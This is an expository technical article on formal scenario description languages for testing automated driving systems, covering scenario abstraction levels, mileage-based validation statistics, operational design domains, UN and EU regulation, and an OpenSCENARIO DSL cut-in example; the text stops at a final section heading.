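# Formal scenario description languages for automated driving and their use in safety testing

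## Scenarios, operating conditions and the limits of test mileage

A scenario description language is a notation for traffic situations that is precise enough for software to read. Engineers use such languages to test automated driving systems, which are the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. Driver assistance, such as a lane-keeping aid or adaptive cruise control, does not count, because a person still drives and can compensate for the system's mistakes. An automated driving system has no such driver, so its developer needs good evidence before release that it can handle the traffic it will meet.

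The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of roads, weather, traffic and other conditions for which its developer designed it. The ODD of a motorway system might include roads with separated carriageways, speeds up to 130 km/h, day and night, dry weather and rain, but exclude snow and construction sites. Tests have to cover the situations that can arise inside the ODD and at its edge, where the system has to detect that it is about to leave.

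An ODD contains conditions but no events. The field describes events using the terms "scene" and "scenario", which go back to a 2015 conference paper by Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings: the lanes, signs and obstacles, the moving road users, the information that actors and observers have about themselves, and the relations among them. A scenario is the development over time through a sequence of scenes. It starts with an initial scene and may also specify actions, events and goals. Both definitions now appear in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that can arise even when no part of the vehicle has broken.

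A common motorway scenario is the cut-in. The tested vehicle, usually called the ego, drives at 90–130 km/h on a three-lane motorway, and a car that is 10–40 km/h slower moves into its lane 10–60 m ahead. In one scene, the two cars drive in neighbouring lanes. A second or two later, the slower car has a wheel across the lane marking. If the ego brakes in time, it is following at a safe distance by the final scene.

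### One cut-in at four levels of detail

People in a development project need different descriptions of this cut-in. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) examined the stages of ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and found that they place contradictory demands on a scenario. Experts who look for hazards at the outset want natural language, engineers who write technical requirements want ranges of physical quantities, and a test bench needs an exact value for each quantity. The paper proposes keeping a functional, a logical and a concrete version of each scenario to meet these three needs respectively. Later work added an abstract scenario between the functional and the logical one.

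| Level | Form | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Plain language | On a motorway, a slower car cuts in closely ahead of the ego. |
| Abstract | Formal constraints | The road has at least two lanes in the same direction. The other car starts in a lane next to the ego's and ends in the ego's lane, ahead of it. It is slower than the ego when it crosses the marking. |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Three lanes; ego at 90–130 km/h; other car 10–40 km/h slower; gap of 10–60 m at the moment of crossing. |
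| Concrete | Every value fixed | Three lanes; ego at 110 km/h; other car at 85 km/h; gap of 30 m at the moment of crossing. |

The word "closely" in the functional version covers very different situations. In the concrete cut-in, the ego hits the other car after 4.3 seconds if neither changes speed. Across the logical ranges, that time varies from 0.9 seconds, with a gap of 10 m and a speed difference of 40 km/h, to 21.6 seconds, with a gap of 60 m and a difference of 10 km/h. Even a drowsy human driver could avoid a collision in the longer case. A real test also needs far more parameters than the table lists, including lane width, the duration of the lane change, and the size and weight of the other vehicle.

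Logical and abstract scenarios are easily confused because both stand for many concrete ones. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them mathematically. It defines a logical scenario as a function that takes one value for each parameter and returns one concrete scenario. Anything that is not a parameter stays fixed. An abstract scenario is a set of constraints in a temporal logic (a logic with expressions for "eventually" or "until"), together with a model of how vehicles can move. Anything the constraints leave open can vary, so the abstract cut-in in the table includes cars that come from the left or the right and cars that brake hard after changing lanes, even though the description doesn't mention them. Abstract scenarios are harder to turn into concrete ones, because finding an instance means solving a system of constraints,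 whereas software can draw thousands of value sets from a logical scenario's parameter ranges in seconds.

The description of a concrete scenario can fix the starting scene and the settings before a run, but the ego's software determines how the run continues. Two software versions can produce different traces, or time-stamped records of what all the actors did, from the same concrete cut-in. If one version slows down as soon as the other car starts to drift, the 30 m gap may never occur. Neurohr and colleagues therefore distinguish the concrete scenario before execution from the one after it, a distinction the 2018 definition left open.

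### Why mileage is weak proof before release

Developers would not need to write scenarios if they could prove a vehicle safe by driving it far enough. Menzel and colleagues noted that long test drives on proving grounds and public roads had been the normal way to validate driver assistance systems. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving the same approach would require for a vehicle without a driver, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND.

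Their benchmark was the US death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call the probability of a death in any one mile F, here 0.0000000109, and the probability of getting through a mile without one R = 1 − F. If the miles are independent of each other, the probability of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ. A system that is exactly as dangerous as the average human driver could get through a short test by luck. The test should be long enough to make such luck improbable, and for 95% confidence its probability may be at most 5%. So Rⁿ = 0.05, and

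n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the required distance is about three times the average distance between two deaths, which was 92 million miles at the 2013 rate. Kalra and Paddock assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

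That figure assumes no deaths along the way. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Proving that a system is better than human drivers takes far more miles than proving that it is no worse. To detect a death rate 20% below the human one, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success if the improvement is real, the fleet would have to cover 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. For an improvement of 5%, the distance is 215 billion miles. Mileage therefore fails as proof for rare harms, which matter most, but it can work for more common ones. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

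The benchmark also has to fit the ODD. Kalra and Paddock used the rate for all US roads and vehicles because they were considering a car that can drive anywhere, and they noted that a more limited system needs a different comparison. If the fatality rate on the relevant roads is half the average, the required distance doubles.

One objection to the calculation is that it assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a system safety mailing list, argued that no developer starts from such ignorance, and that the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers could justify beforehand. This is surely more realistic, but mileage alone is still not enough. By the same contributor's account, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence,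 which has to come from sources other than road driving.

The 2016 calculation still holds, but fleets have grown. The US fatality rate for 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the threshold to 294 million miles. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, roughly the distance that looked out of reach in 2016. But Waymo accumulated those miles in service, after the decision to release. The company describes its road data as "retrospective validation" and judges readiness by its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated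 use. The total also spans many versions of the product. As the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer cautioned in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, software and vehicles keep changing while the miles add up.

### What scenario tests offer, and what they give up

Menzel and colleagues presented scenarios as the alternative to proving safety by distance driven. The tester creates difficult situations and varies them deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. Most motorway miles contain nothing of interest. A cut-in at 10 m with a speed difference of 40 km/h may occur very rarely on the road, but a simulator can stage it as often as needed. The tester can also rerun the same concrete scenario after a software update, and any change in the outcome is due to the update, provided that the rest of the test setup behaves identically. Menzel and colleagues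 add that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when someone states the behaviour expected of the ego vehicle and chooses the means of testing, such as a simulator or a proving ground.

Scenario tests do not preserve the natural frequency of events. Suppose a tester varies the logical cut-in scenario in steps of 10 km/h and 10 m, which gives five ego speeds, four speed differences and six gaps, or 120 concrete scenarios. The ego collides in one of them. This failure rate of one in 120 does not directly give the failure rate on the road, because the tester chose the cases for even spacing, not for how often they occur in traffic. The system is dangerous if the fatal combination accounts for one in a thousand real cut-ins, but the same test result might be tolerable if it accounts for one in a billion. A test fleet in ordinary traffic encounters each situation about as often as future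 customers will, at least if it drives the same roads at the same hours, so its crash rate does not need to be corrected for how often situations occur.

The definition of a logical scenario allows a probability distribution for each parameter range, as well as correlations between parameters, such as lane width and the radius of a curve. With good data on real cut-ins, an analyst can then weight the 120 results by how often each case occurs, although estimating risk this way has its own statistical problems. Weighting also cannot account for situations that no one thought to include in the scenario suite, even though a car could encounter them on a public road.

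### What makes a description formal

Laboratories can repeat a test or compare their results only if they all read its description the same way. Natural language does not ensure this. Menzel and colleagues observed that experts from different fields use different terms and give different amounts of detail. For example, an informal test catalogue might contain the entry "slower car cuts in 30 m ahead". One laboratory might measure the 30 m from bumper to bumper and another between the cars' centres, which makes the gap between the bumpers several metres shorter. If one also starts the clock when the indicator comes on and the other when a wheel touches the lane marking, both could report a pass after running different tests.

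A formal description has a fixed grammar, which determines which statements are well formed, and a defined meaning, which determines exactly which courses of events each statement covers. Neurohr and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language that has one basic kind of statement, the position and velocity of a single vehicle, and three ways to build larger ones: "and", "or" and "eventually". One description in it says that the vehicle starts at the point (−50, 100) with velocity (10, −5) and eventually either passes (150, 0) at the same velocity or stands still at (0, 0). The language allows 20 units of time. A vehicle that holds its velocity for that long moves by (200, −100) and arrives at (150, 0), so its run satisfies the description. A vehicle that starts the same way but stops at (0, 0) within that time also satisfies it. A program can check this from a recorded trace without anyone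 having to judge what the author of the description meant.

Machine checking is also useful before a test. An informal catalogue can contain a cut-in from the left while the ego vehicle is already in the leftmost lane, and nobody may notice until an engineer tries to build it. Given a formal description, a constraint solver can show that no such situation exists. For some very expressive logics, however, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a description has any instance. Designers of practical tools therefore tend to use only logics, or parts of logics, in which the question is decidable. Formality also doesn't guarantee relevance, since a flawless description may specify a cut-in that poses no danger.

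### From PEGASUS to the current standards

Scenario-based testing took shape in publicly funded research, much of it German. In *Ein Beitrag zur Terminologie für den szenarienbasierten Testansatz automatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, Steimle, Bagschik and colleagues name four projects that pursued it: PEGASUS, aFAS, ENABLE-S3 and Ko-HAF. They also complain that the approach had no uniform terminology. PEGASUS became the best known of the four. Menzel and colleagues, at the Technical University of Braunschweig, first presented their three levels at a German workshop in 2017 and later thanked PEGASUS members for discussing the levels with them.

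Neurohr and colleagues trace two lines of work that followed. The practical one began with the need to supply simulators with scenarios. The software company VIRES promoted OpenSCENARIO, a machine-readable format for concrete scenarios, within the PEGASUS and ENABLE-S3 projects. The standards association ASAM later took over the format, and version 1.1 added parameter ranges, which let it describe logical scenarios as well. A car manufacturer used OpenSCENARIO to write automated lane-keeping scenarios derived from UN Regulation No. 157.

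The other line of work came from logic. In 2011 researchers published a logic for proving that lane changes on a motorway are safe, and from 2017 others developed a visual notation for constraints on traffic. Companies became interested as they turned to city driving, which has too many possible situations for hand-written parameter lists to cover. A definition of the abstract scenario appeared in 2021, and a year later ASAM published OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for describing abstract scenarios. ASAM's *Terms and definitions* describes an abstract scenario as one at "the level of the scenario intent". The older format continues as OpenSCENARIO XML.

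The standards differ from the original definitions in some places. Menzel and colleagues allowed a logical scenario to contain conditions that link its parameters, for instance that an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes. Practitioners did not adopt these conditions, and ASAM left them out of the XML format.

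## Listing the situations that must be tested

A scenario suite can only test situations that someone thought to include, so developers list the situations before writing them in a formal language. A development team usually derives the list from the ODD by asking what the vehicle must be able to do under each set of conditions. It then adds situations from hazard analyses, traffic recordings, crash reports and the traffic code. Regulators in Europe and at the United Nations now want to see how the manufacturer arrived at its list.

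### Describing the operating conditions

Two engineers can interpret "motorways in good weather" differently. ISO 34503, an international standard published in 2023, gives them a common vocabulary. It divides operating conditions into scenery (road types, lanes, junctions, tunnels), environmental conditions (rain, fog, light, radio connections) and dynamic elements (surrounding traffic and the ego vehicle's speed). Each category contains narrower terms that can be given measurable limits. For example, the description of the motorway system can specify a maximum rainfall in millimetres per hour instead of "light rain", although this limit helps only if the car can recognise it.

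The description also needs a rule for conditions its author did not mention. If the ODD contains only what the author listed, a motorway ODD without an entry for fog excludes fog. If it contains everything the author did not rule out, the same text includes fog, and the team has to test it. The first rule is safer because a forgotten entry makes the ODD smaller instead of larger. ASAM's OpenODD project addresses the format of ODD descriptions. A machine-readable description would let a program check whether a scenario lies inside the ODD.

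The roads where a company wants to deploy its vehicles may not match the ODD. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on the system safety of automated driving, therefore lists the conditions at the place of deployment, called the target operational domain, separately from the ODD. The example motorway system excludes construction sites, but its target motorway will have some every summer. This mismatch adds a scenario in which the ego approaches a construction site and has to recognise it early enough to hand over or stop. In the European research project Hi-Drive, Bolovinou and colleagues likewise defined separate test conditions for normal operation within the ODD and for an extended ODD.

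Even a complete ODD description doesn't cover how other people drive. A company could move its motorway system to a country with the same kinds of road, weather and vehicles, and find that drivers there cut in at half the distance. In April 2026, WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, asked for a correction to draft UN guidance because an ODD doesn't define traffic behaviour. Its proposal appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), part of an online index of UN papers on vehicle rules.

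### Six layers and the skills they call for

Once the ODD is written down, a team needs to classify what can appear in it. The usual scheme has six layers and developed from the PEGASUS project. The table applies it to the motorway ODD and shows how each layer can change the cut-in.

| Layer | On the motorway | Effect on the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Lanes, curves, ramps, markings, signs | The other car comes from a slip road that is about to end. |
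| 2. Roadside structures | Noise barriers, guard rails, bridges | In a tight curve, a barrier hides the other car until late. |
| 3. Temporary changes | A lane closed after a crash | The other car has to change lanes and brakes while doing so. |
| 4. Moving objects | Cars, lorries, motorcycles | A lorry close behind limits how hard the ego can safely brake. |
| 5. Environment | Day and night, dry weather and rain | Spray hides the lane marking, and the wet road lengthens braking. |
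| 6. Digital information | Map data, messages from other vehicles and from signs | An outdated map shows two lanes where there are three. |

Each object belongs to one layer, so two people who describe the same stretch of road sort its contents in the same way. The layers also help a team notice what it has left out. If its scenarios differ only in layer 4, the team has probably not thought about light, spray or faulty maps.

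The layers contain only conditions and objects. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) argues that an ODD specifies where a system may operate but not what it must be shown to do there. The paper adds 21 behavioural competencies, driving skills such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. It derives them from the six layers and groups them under highways, urban roads and hubs. Combining a competency with the possible values of each layer produces a family of concrete scenarios.

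The method is systematic, but the number of families grows quickly. With three road shapes, two kinds of roadside, four combinations of light and weather, and a correct or an outdated map, the single competency of responding to a cut-in has 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 contexts. Testing each context with the earlier example's 120 combinations of speed and gap takes 5,760 tests, and ten competencies of similar size need 57,600. Many of these tests are redundant, since a noise barrier on a straight road changes little about a cut-in. Someone has to decide which combinations to drop, and that choice can reintroduce the gaps the method was meant to close. Metrics of how well the remaining tests cover the ODD can expose some of these gaps.

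ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, limits the number of situations by narrowing its scope. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the framework applies to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, the human-machine interface and cybersecurity. Its traffic scenarios combine the ego vehicle's location (main carriageway, merge or exit), its manoeuvre (keeping or changing lanes) and another vehicle's manoeuvre (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or braking), which gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 situations. The scheme covers every combination of these categories, which makes it attractive for an audit. However, it does not include hazards such as a ladder on the road or a driver going the wrong way, so a team has to find those by other means.

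### Sources of situations and their blind spots

*Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2023), from the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM, distinguishes scenarios derived from analysing a particular system and its field of use from external scenarios that exist before that analysis. A team needs both, because a list built from its system's design will reflect the designers' assumptions, while a general list cannot cover the weaknesses peculiar to one sensor set.

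**Hazard analysis** is a system-specific method. Engineers take a function, such as detecting a vehicle in the next lane, and ask what happens if it responds too late, fails to respond, or reports a vehicle that isn't there. They then look for conditions that could cause the failure. A camera may lose a white trailer against a bright sky, or a radar may mistake a metal bridge for an obstacle. Engineers combine each condition with a traffic situation to form a scenario, such as a white trailer cutting in while the sun is low. The method can find these dangers before the first prototype drives, but it depends on the participants' imagination and doesn't show how often the situation occurs. Some teams try to reduce their reliance on imagination by working through a fixed structure. In *Validation of Safety of the Intended Functionality for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Khan and Vijay derive scenarios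 from a tree of static and dynamic actors, using intelligent speed assistance as their example.

**Recorded driving** supplies the frequencies and realistic ranges for parameters such as the 10–60 m gap. Most of a recording is uneventful, so analysts need a measure that picks out the critical moments. The European Commission tested such measures on SHRP2, a large collection of recordings from ordinary drivers in the United States, and presented the results to a UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the presentation, the data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If an analyst picks one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead rates the crash as more critical in 88% of cases (a score of 0.883), and the time to collision does so in 83% (0.832). The Commission wants the measures for monitoring vehicles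 in service, but anyone who uses them to search recordings for scenarios must expect to miss some dangerous moments.

Rare events are a harder problem for recordings than imperfect filters. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, each of which occurs independently and on average once per million kilometres. The chance that a million kilometres of recordings contain no instance of a given kind is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so about 368 of the 1,000 kinds will be missing. But a car will meet one of the missing kinds about every 2,700 km, or 27 hours of driving at 100 km/h. Recordings of human drivers also can't show how people behave around an automated vehicle, for example whether they cut in more boldly because they expect it to yield.

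**Crash reports** help a team check that it has not overlooked a common way of crashing. In 2007, for example, NHTSA used national crash data to sort what happens just before a collision into 37 types. But the reports cover events that caused harm, so they contain little about near misses, and investigators often have to reconstruct speeds and distances afterwards. More importantly, human crashes reflect human weaknesses, and a drunk driver drifting out of the lane is a poor model of how software fails. Other drivers' errors are still relevant because the ego will encounter them. Crashes of automated vehicles are more informative, and the United States now collects reports of them. Companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025 under a standing order on crash reporting, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for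 Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). These reports arrive only after deployment, so they help the next version of a system more than the first.

**Traffic law** covers situations that are missing from crash data and typical recordings. DGITM's *What is the contribution of lists of functional scenarios?* (2024) treats the highway code as one source of scenarios. German law, for instance, requires drivers on a slow-moving motorway to leave a lane free for emergency vehicles. Failing to do so rarely causes a collision, so it hardly appears in crash statistics, but an automated car that blocks an ambulance has still failed. The code is a weak source of scenarios in which someone breaks the law. A team that tested only lawful traffic would never stage a dangerous cut-in, for example, because the code forbids it.

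A team that has collected situations from all these sources must still choose which to test. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French methodological document, describes two approaches. In the deductive approach, the team generates a large set of scenarios and extracts those that best represent it, especially the severe ones. In the inductive approach, experts write the list directly, as they did for NHTSA's 2007 and 2018 lists and the functional scenarios in the EU's regulation. An expert list is short and easy to audit. According to the document, however, the EU's list mostly covers situations with two actors. A cut-in with a lorry close behind the ego vehicle involves three, and it is harder than either two-vehicle situation alone because braking for the vehicle cutting in increases the danger from the lorry.

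### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 helps developers think about what is still missing by dividing scenarios into four areas, according to whether the development team knows the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. Known scenarios without a hazard need little beyond a repeat test after each change. Known hazardous scenarios need a remedy, such as better software, an additional sensor or a smaller ODD. For example, if the motorway system cannot detect lane markings through heavy spray, its developer can lower the maximum rainfall in which it is allowed to operate. Unknown scenarios without a hazard do no harm.

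Hazardous scenarios that nobody knows about can't be listed, so the team can only reduce their number by searching for them through randomised simulations, long drives on varied roads, and reports from vehicles in service. Each scenario they find moves into the known area, where engineers can deal with it. The team then has to argue that the remaining unknown area is small enough. The list alone can't support this argument, as the missing kinds in the calculation above show. A list is clearly unfinished if it keeps growing with every thousand kilometres of driving, but it may also stop growing only because one search method has stopped finding new scenarios.

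Whether a scenario is classified as hazardous depends on the system and its software version. A software update can make a harmless scenario hazardous, and one car may fail in a scenario that another handles easily. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) states that the scenario-based approach makes it difficult to ensure completeness.

It suggests using ISO 29119, a general software testing standard, where the ISO standards on driving scenarios lack detail about processes and documentation.

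### Tagging and sharing scenarios

A list of several thousand entries is useful only if people can search it. ISO 34504, published in 2024, sets out categories and tags for this purpose. An engineer might tag the running example as a motorway scenario with a car cutting in from the right, by day, on a dry road. A colleague can then search for all cut-ins at night in rain, and an empty result indicates a gap in the list. Without common tags, engineers might label the same event "cut-in" in one catalogue and "lane change by other vehicle" in another, then count it twice when they merge the two.

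Several groups share their scenarios. WMG leads Safety Pool, a database to which different organisations can contribute. France presented its industrial library ADScene to the UN's working party on automated vehicles in January 2024, and the International Telecommunication Union submitted a scenario catalogue in the same week, as GlobalAutoRegs records. Sharing saves companies from rediscovering the same hazards. The size of a database is a poor guide to its value, because 100,000 variations of one cut-in don't test how a system responds to a wrong-way driver. A developer can also tune a system to scenarios it knows in advance, so an examiner has reason to hold some back or change their parameter values.

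### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two closely related texts on automated driving systems, which differ mainly in legal effect. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Such regulations are binding on countries that apply them, and members recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template for national rules under a 1998 agreement, whose members also include the United States, China and Canada. Members are expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of it, or to explain in writing why they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

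No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that entry into force would take roughly a month, but the treaty procedure is slower. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls the text a draft and gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and enter into force the same day. It will not apply in countries that have objected or have given notice that they don't intend to apply it on that date.

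Both texts require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) adds that the system must respond appropriately in normal, critical and failure scenarios. For the motorway system, a normal scenario might be a cut-in with a gap of 60 m, a critical one the same manoeuvre at 10 m, and a failure scenario a cut-in just after the front radar has stopped working. The manufacturer has to combine simulation, track tests and public-road tests. Simulation can run thousands of variations, if the simulator meets the rules' credibility criteria. Track tests show how the real car brakes and steers in a few of them, and public-road tests add situations that no one staged.

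The results go into a safety case. The authority reviews it together with the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes the company uses to find and control risks. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety-related incidents, each of which can reveal a situation missing from the scenario list.

Regulators arrive at a list in a similar way to the one above. In a January 2026 draft, the relevant annex is titled "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios, and the authority examines those choices. Draft UN guidance on testing fallback responses, which are what the system does when it can no longer continue normally, illustrates how much discretion the manufacturer has. An April 2026 proposal from the European Commission,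 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and justify their number. The proposal removed earlier references to statistical methods for determining the sample size.

Authorities can run their own checks. Another draft passage of the guidance, described by GlobalAutoRegs, lets the assessor choose confirmatory tests based on the system description and the claims in the safety case. These tests may be virtual and may lie inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. A further passage in GlobalAutoRegs lets assessors change the starting conditions or parameter ranges of scenarios the manufacturer has already run, to see whether the evidence is representative. For example, if the manufacturer tested cut-ins at 10, 20 and 30 m, an assessor could ask for 14 m with a wet road, which would expose a safety case that holds only at the values the manufacturer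 picked.

The published accounts of the UN texts mention neither a compulsory scenario language nor a minimum coverage percentage, and both would fit poorly with the texts' design. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that there is no single bright-line performance metric. Regulators do audit whether the scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, but the auditor largely decides what counts as "reasonably foreseeable". Two authorities could therefore disagree about the same list, even though each is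 supposed to recognise the other's approvals.

The guidance should reduce such differences, but the World Forum may adopt it only in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), about two months after No. 185 is due to enter into force. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed to requirements in No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and to assessment provisions that have no matching requirement.

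### The European Union's scenario lists

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, are more specific. An appendix to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out principles for deriving scenarios. The manufacturer analyses the ODD, identifies the objects and events that the vehicle must detect and respond to, and derives behavioural competencies from them. These steps lead to nominal scenarios. The appendix then covers critical and failure scenarios and, last, the assumptions used to turn logical scenarios into concrete ones. The regulation adopts the levels of detail from the research literature but does not require a particular notation or set a coverage percentage. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has separate appendices on scenario generation and coverage and on safety targets.

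In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) exempted automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, from the EU limit of 1,500 registrations per year for each type of fully automated vehicle. The amendment also added a list of test scenarios. The manufacturer selects those that fit its ODD, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios.

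Some tests are quite exact. In one, the tester places a small object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and within the first metre after a ramp reaches a constant slope. The car must stop, then continue once the object is gone. Other tests are functional scenarios that leave the decisive values open. A moving object must cross the car's path in a way that causes "a high risk of collision", and another vehicle must arrive at a junction "approximately at the same time" as the car. Two laboratories could stage these scenarios at different speeds and distances.

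The obstacle test is also weak because the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that overlooks a crawling child could therefore pass with a larger dummy, unless the authority uses its power to ask for more. The general duty to avoid all collisions in the direction of travel still applies, but the listed test would not reveal the violation.

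### The United States

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving systems, and no federal rule specifies which scenarios a developer must test, in which language to write them or how many are enough. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating such vehicles. It withdrew the proposal on 25 June 2026, as Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports, one day after the US delegation voted for the GTR. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until 31 July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on behavioural competencies, the safety case, and verification and validation.

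This could change with a rulemaking that NHTSA began on 10 March 2026. US law requires a federal vehicle safety standard to state its requirements in objective terms, and NHTSA notes that the test procedures must also be objective and must let a manufacturer verify that its vehicle complies. The UN approach, in which an assessor judges whether a safety case is convincing, does not fit easily with these requirements. A US standard may have to specify scenarios and pass marks that the UN texts leave to manufacturers and authorities, and wording such as "approximately at the same time" would hardly be precise enough for that purpose.

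## Choosing a language and writing a scenario

A simulator can run a listed situation as a test only if someone has written it in a notation the simulator can read. OpenSCENARIO DSL is the most ambitious of these notations because it can describe abstract, logical and concrete scenarios. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a programming language for a single field. ASAM (2026) designed the standard for large-scale testing in simulation and on proving grounds, and released version 2.2.0 on 19 March 2026.

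### The cut-in as a program

The program below describes the abstract cut-in. Its layout follows the programming language Python, so indentation shows which lines belong together.

```
import osc.standard

scenario cut_in:
    ego: vehicle
    cutter: vehicle
    motorway: road with:
        keep(it.min_lanes >= 2)
    from_side: side_left_right
    ego_speed: speed
    slower_by: speed
    gap: length
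    keep(slower_by > 0kph)
    keep(gap > 0m)

    do serial:
        approach: parallel(overlap: equal, duration: [2s..20s]):
            ego.drive() with:
                along(motorway)
                speed(speed: ego_speed, at: start)
            cutter.drive() with:
                along(motorway)
                lane(side_of: ego, side: from_side)
        enter: parallel(overlap: equal, duration: [4s..8s]):
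            ego.drive()
            cutter.drive() with:
                lane(same_as: ego, at: start)
                position(distance: gap, ahead_of: ego, at: start)
                speed(speed: slower_by, slower_than: ego, at: start)
            one_of:
                cutter.drive() with:
                    keep_speed()
                cutter.drive() with:
                    speed(speed: 40kph, at: end)
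```

The `import` line loads ASAM's domain model, a library of types such as `vehicle` and `road` and actions such as `drive()`. The program then declares its actors, the ego and the vehicle that cuts in. `cutter` can be any vehicle, from a small car to a lorry. An engineer still has to tell the tool which vehicle runs the software under test. ASAM's tutorial avoids this step by using `sut.vehicle` (for "system under test"), a vehicle that exists before the scenario begins.

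Each `keep` line is a constraint. In `keep(it.min_lanes >= 2)`, `it` refers to the road, which must have at least two lanes. This constraint alone doesn't ensure that the road is a motorway. According to a comment in one of the examples in ASAM's *Annex A*, the lanes must also be driving lanes. A finished cut-in scenario would include that condition and require the lanes to run in the same direction.

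`from_side`, `ego_speed`, `slower_by` and `gap` are parameters. According to ASAM's *7.3 Types*, a tool chooses a value for each parameter within the constraints before the run, and that value does not change during the run. Quantities that do change, such as a car's current speed, are variables, and a `keep` line cannot restrict them directly.

The behaviour follows the word `do`. `serial` runs phases one after another without a pause, so `enter` begins when `approach` ends. `parallel` runs several behaviours during the same period. By default they only have to start together, but `overlap: equal` makes them end together too. `one_of` gives alternatives. Here, once the other car is in the ego's lane, it either keeps its speed or slows to 40 km/h by the end of the phase. The abstract cut-in in the earlier table left this behaviour open, and a team might narrow it this way to test both cases.

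The lines inside the `with` blocks are modifiers, which restrict how an actor carries out an action. ASAM's *8.9 Movement modifiers* gives each of them an optional setting, `at`, with the values `start`, `end` and `all`. The default is `all`, so the other car must stay in the neighbouring lane throughout `approach`. It must be in the ego's lane when `enter` starts. Since no time passes between the phases, `approach` must end and `enter` must start as the car crosses from one lane to the other. The gap and the speed difference therefore apply at the crossing, as the running example requires.

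ASAM's own examples usually put a lane change into one phase, with the neighbouring lane `at: start` and the ego's lane `at: end`. This is shorter, but a gap set `at: end` applies when the phase ends, which may be seconds after the vehicle crosses into the ego's lane. By then the ego has probably begun to brake.

Two details of the program need checking against the tool that will run it. The first is whether a gap is measured from bumper to bumper or between the cars' centres. The modifier for sideways distance, `lateral()`, has a setting for this, but `position()` has none, and the comment beside it in an example in ASAM's annex reads "distance is currently measured center to center(?)". For two cars 4.5 m long, a 10 m gap between centres leaves 5.5 m between bumpers. At a speed difference of 40 km/h, the ego would then have 0.5 seconds until the collision instead of 0.9. The second detail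 is `slower_than`. According to the description of `speed()`, a tool adds the stated value to the other vehicle's speed, with no exception for `slower_than`. ASAM surely intends subtraction, but a tool that followed the description literally would make the car faster than the ego.

### The set of accepted traces

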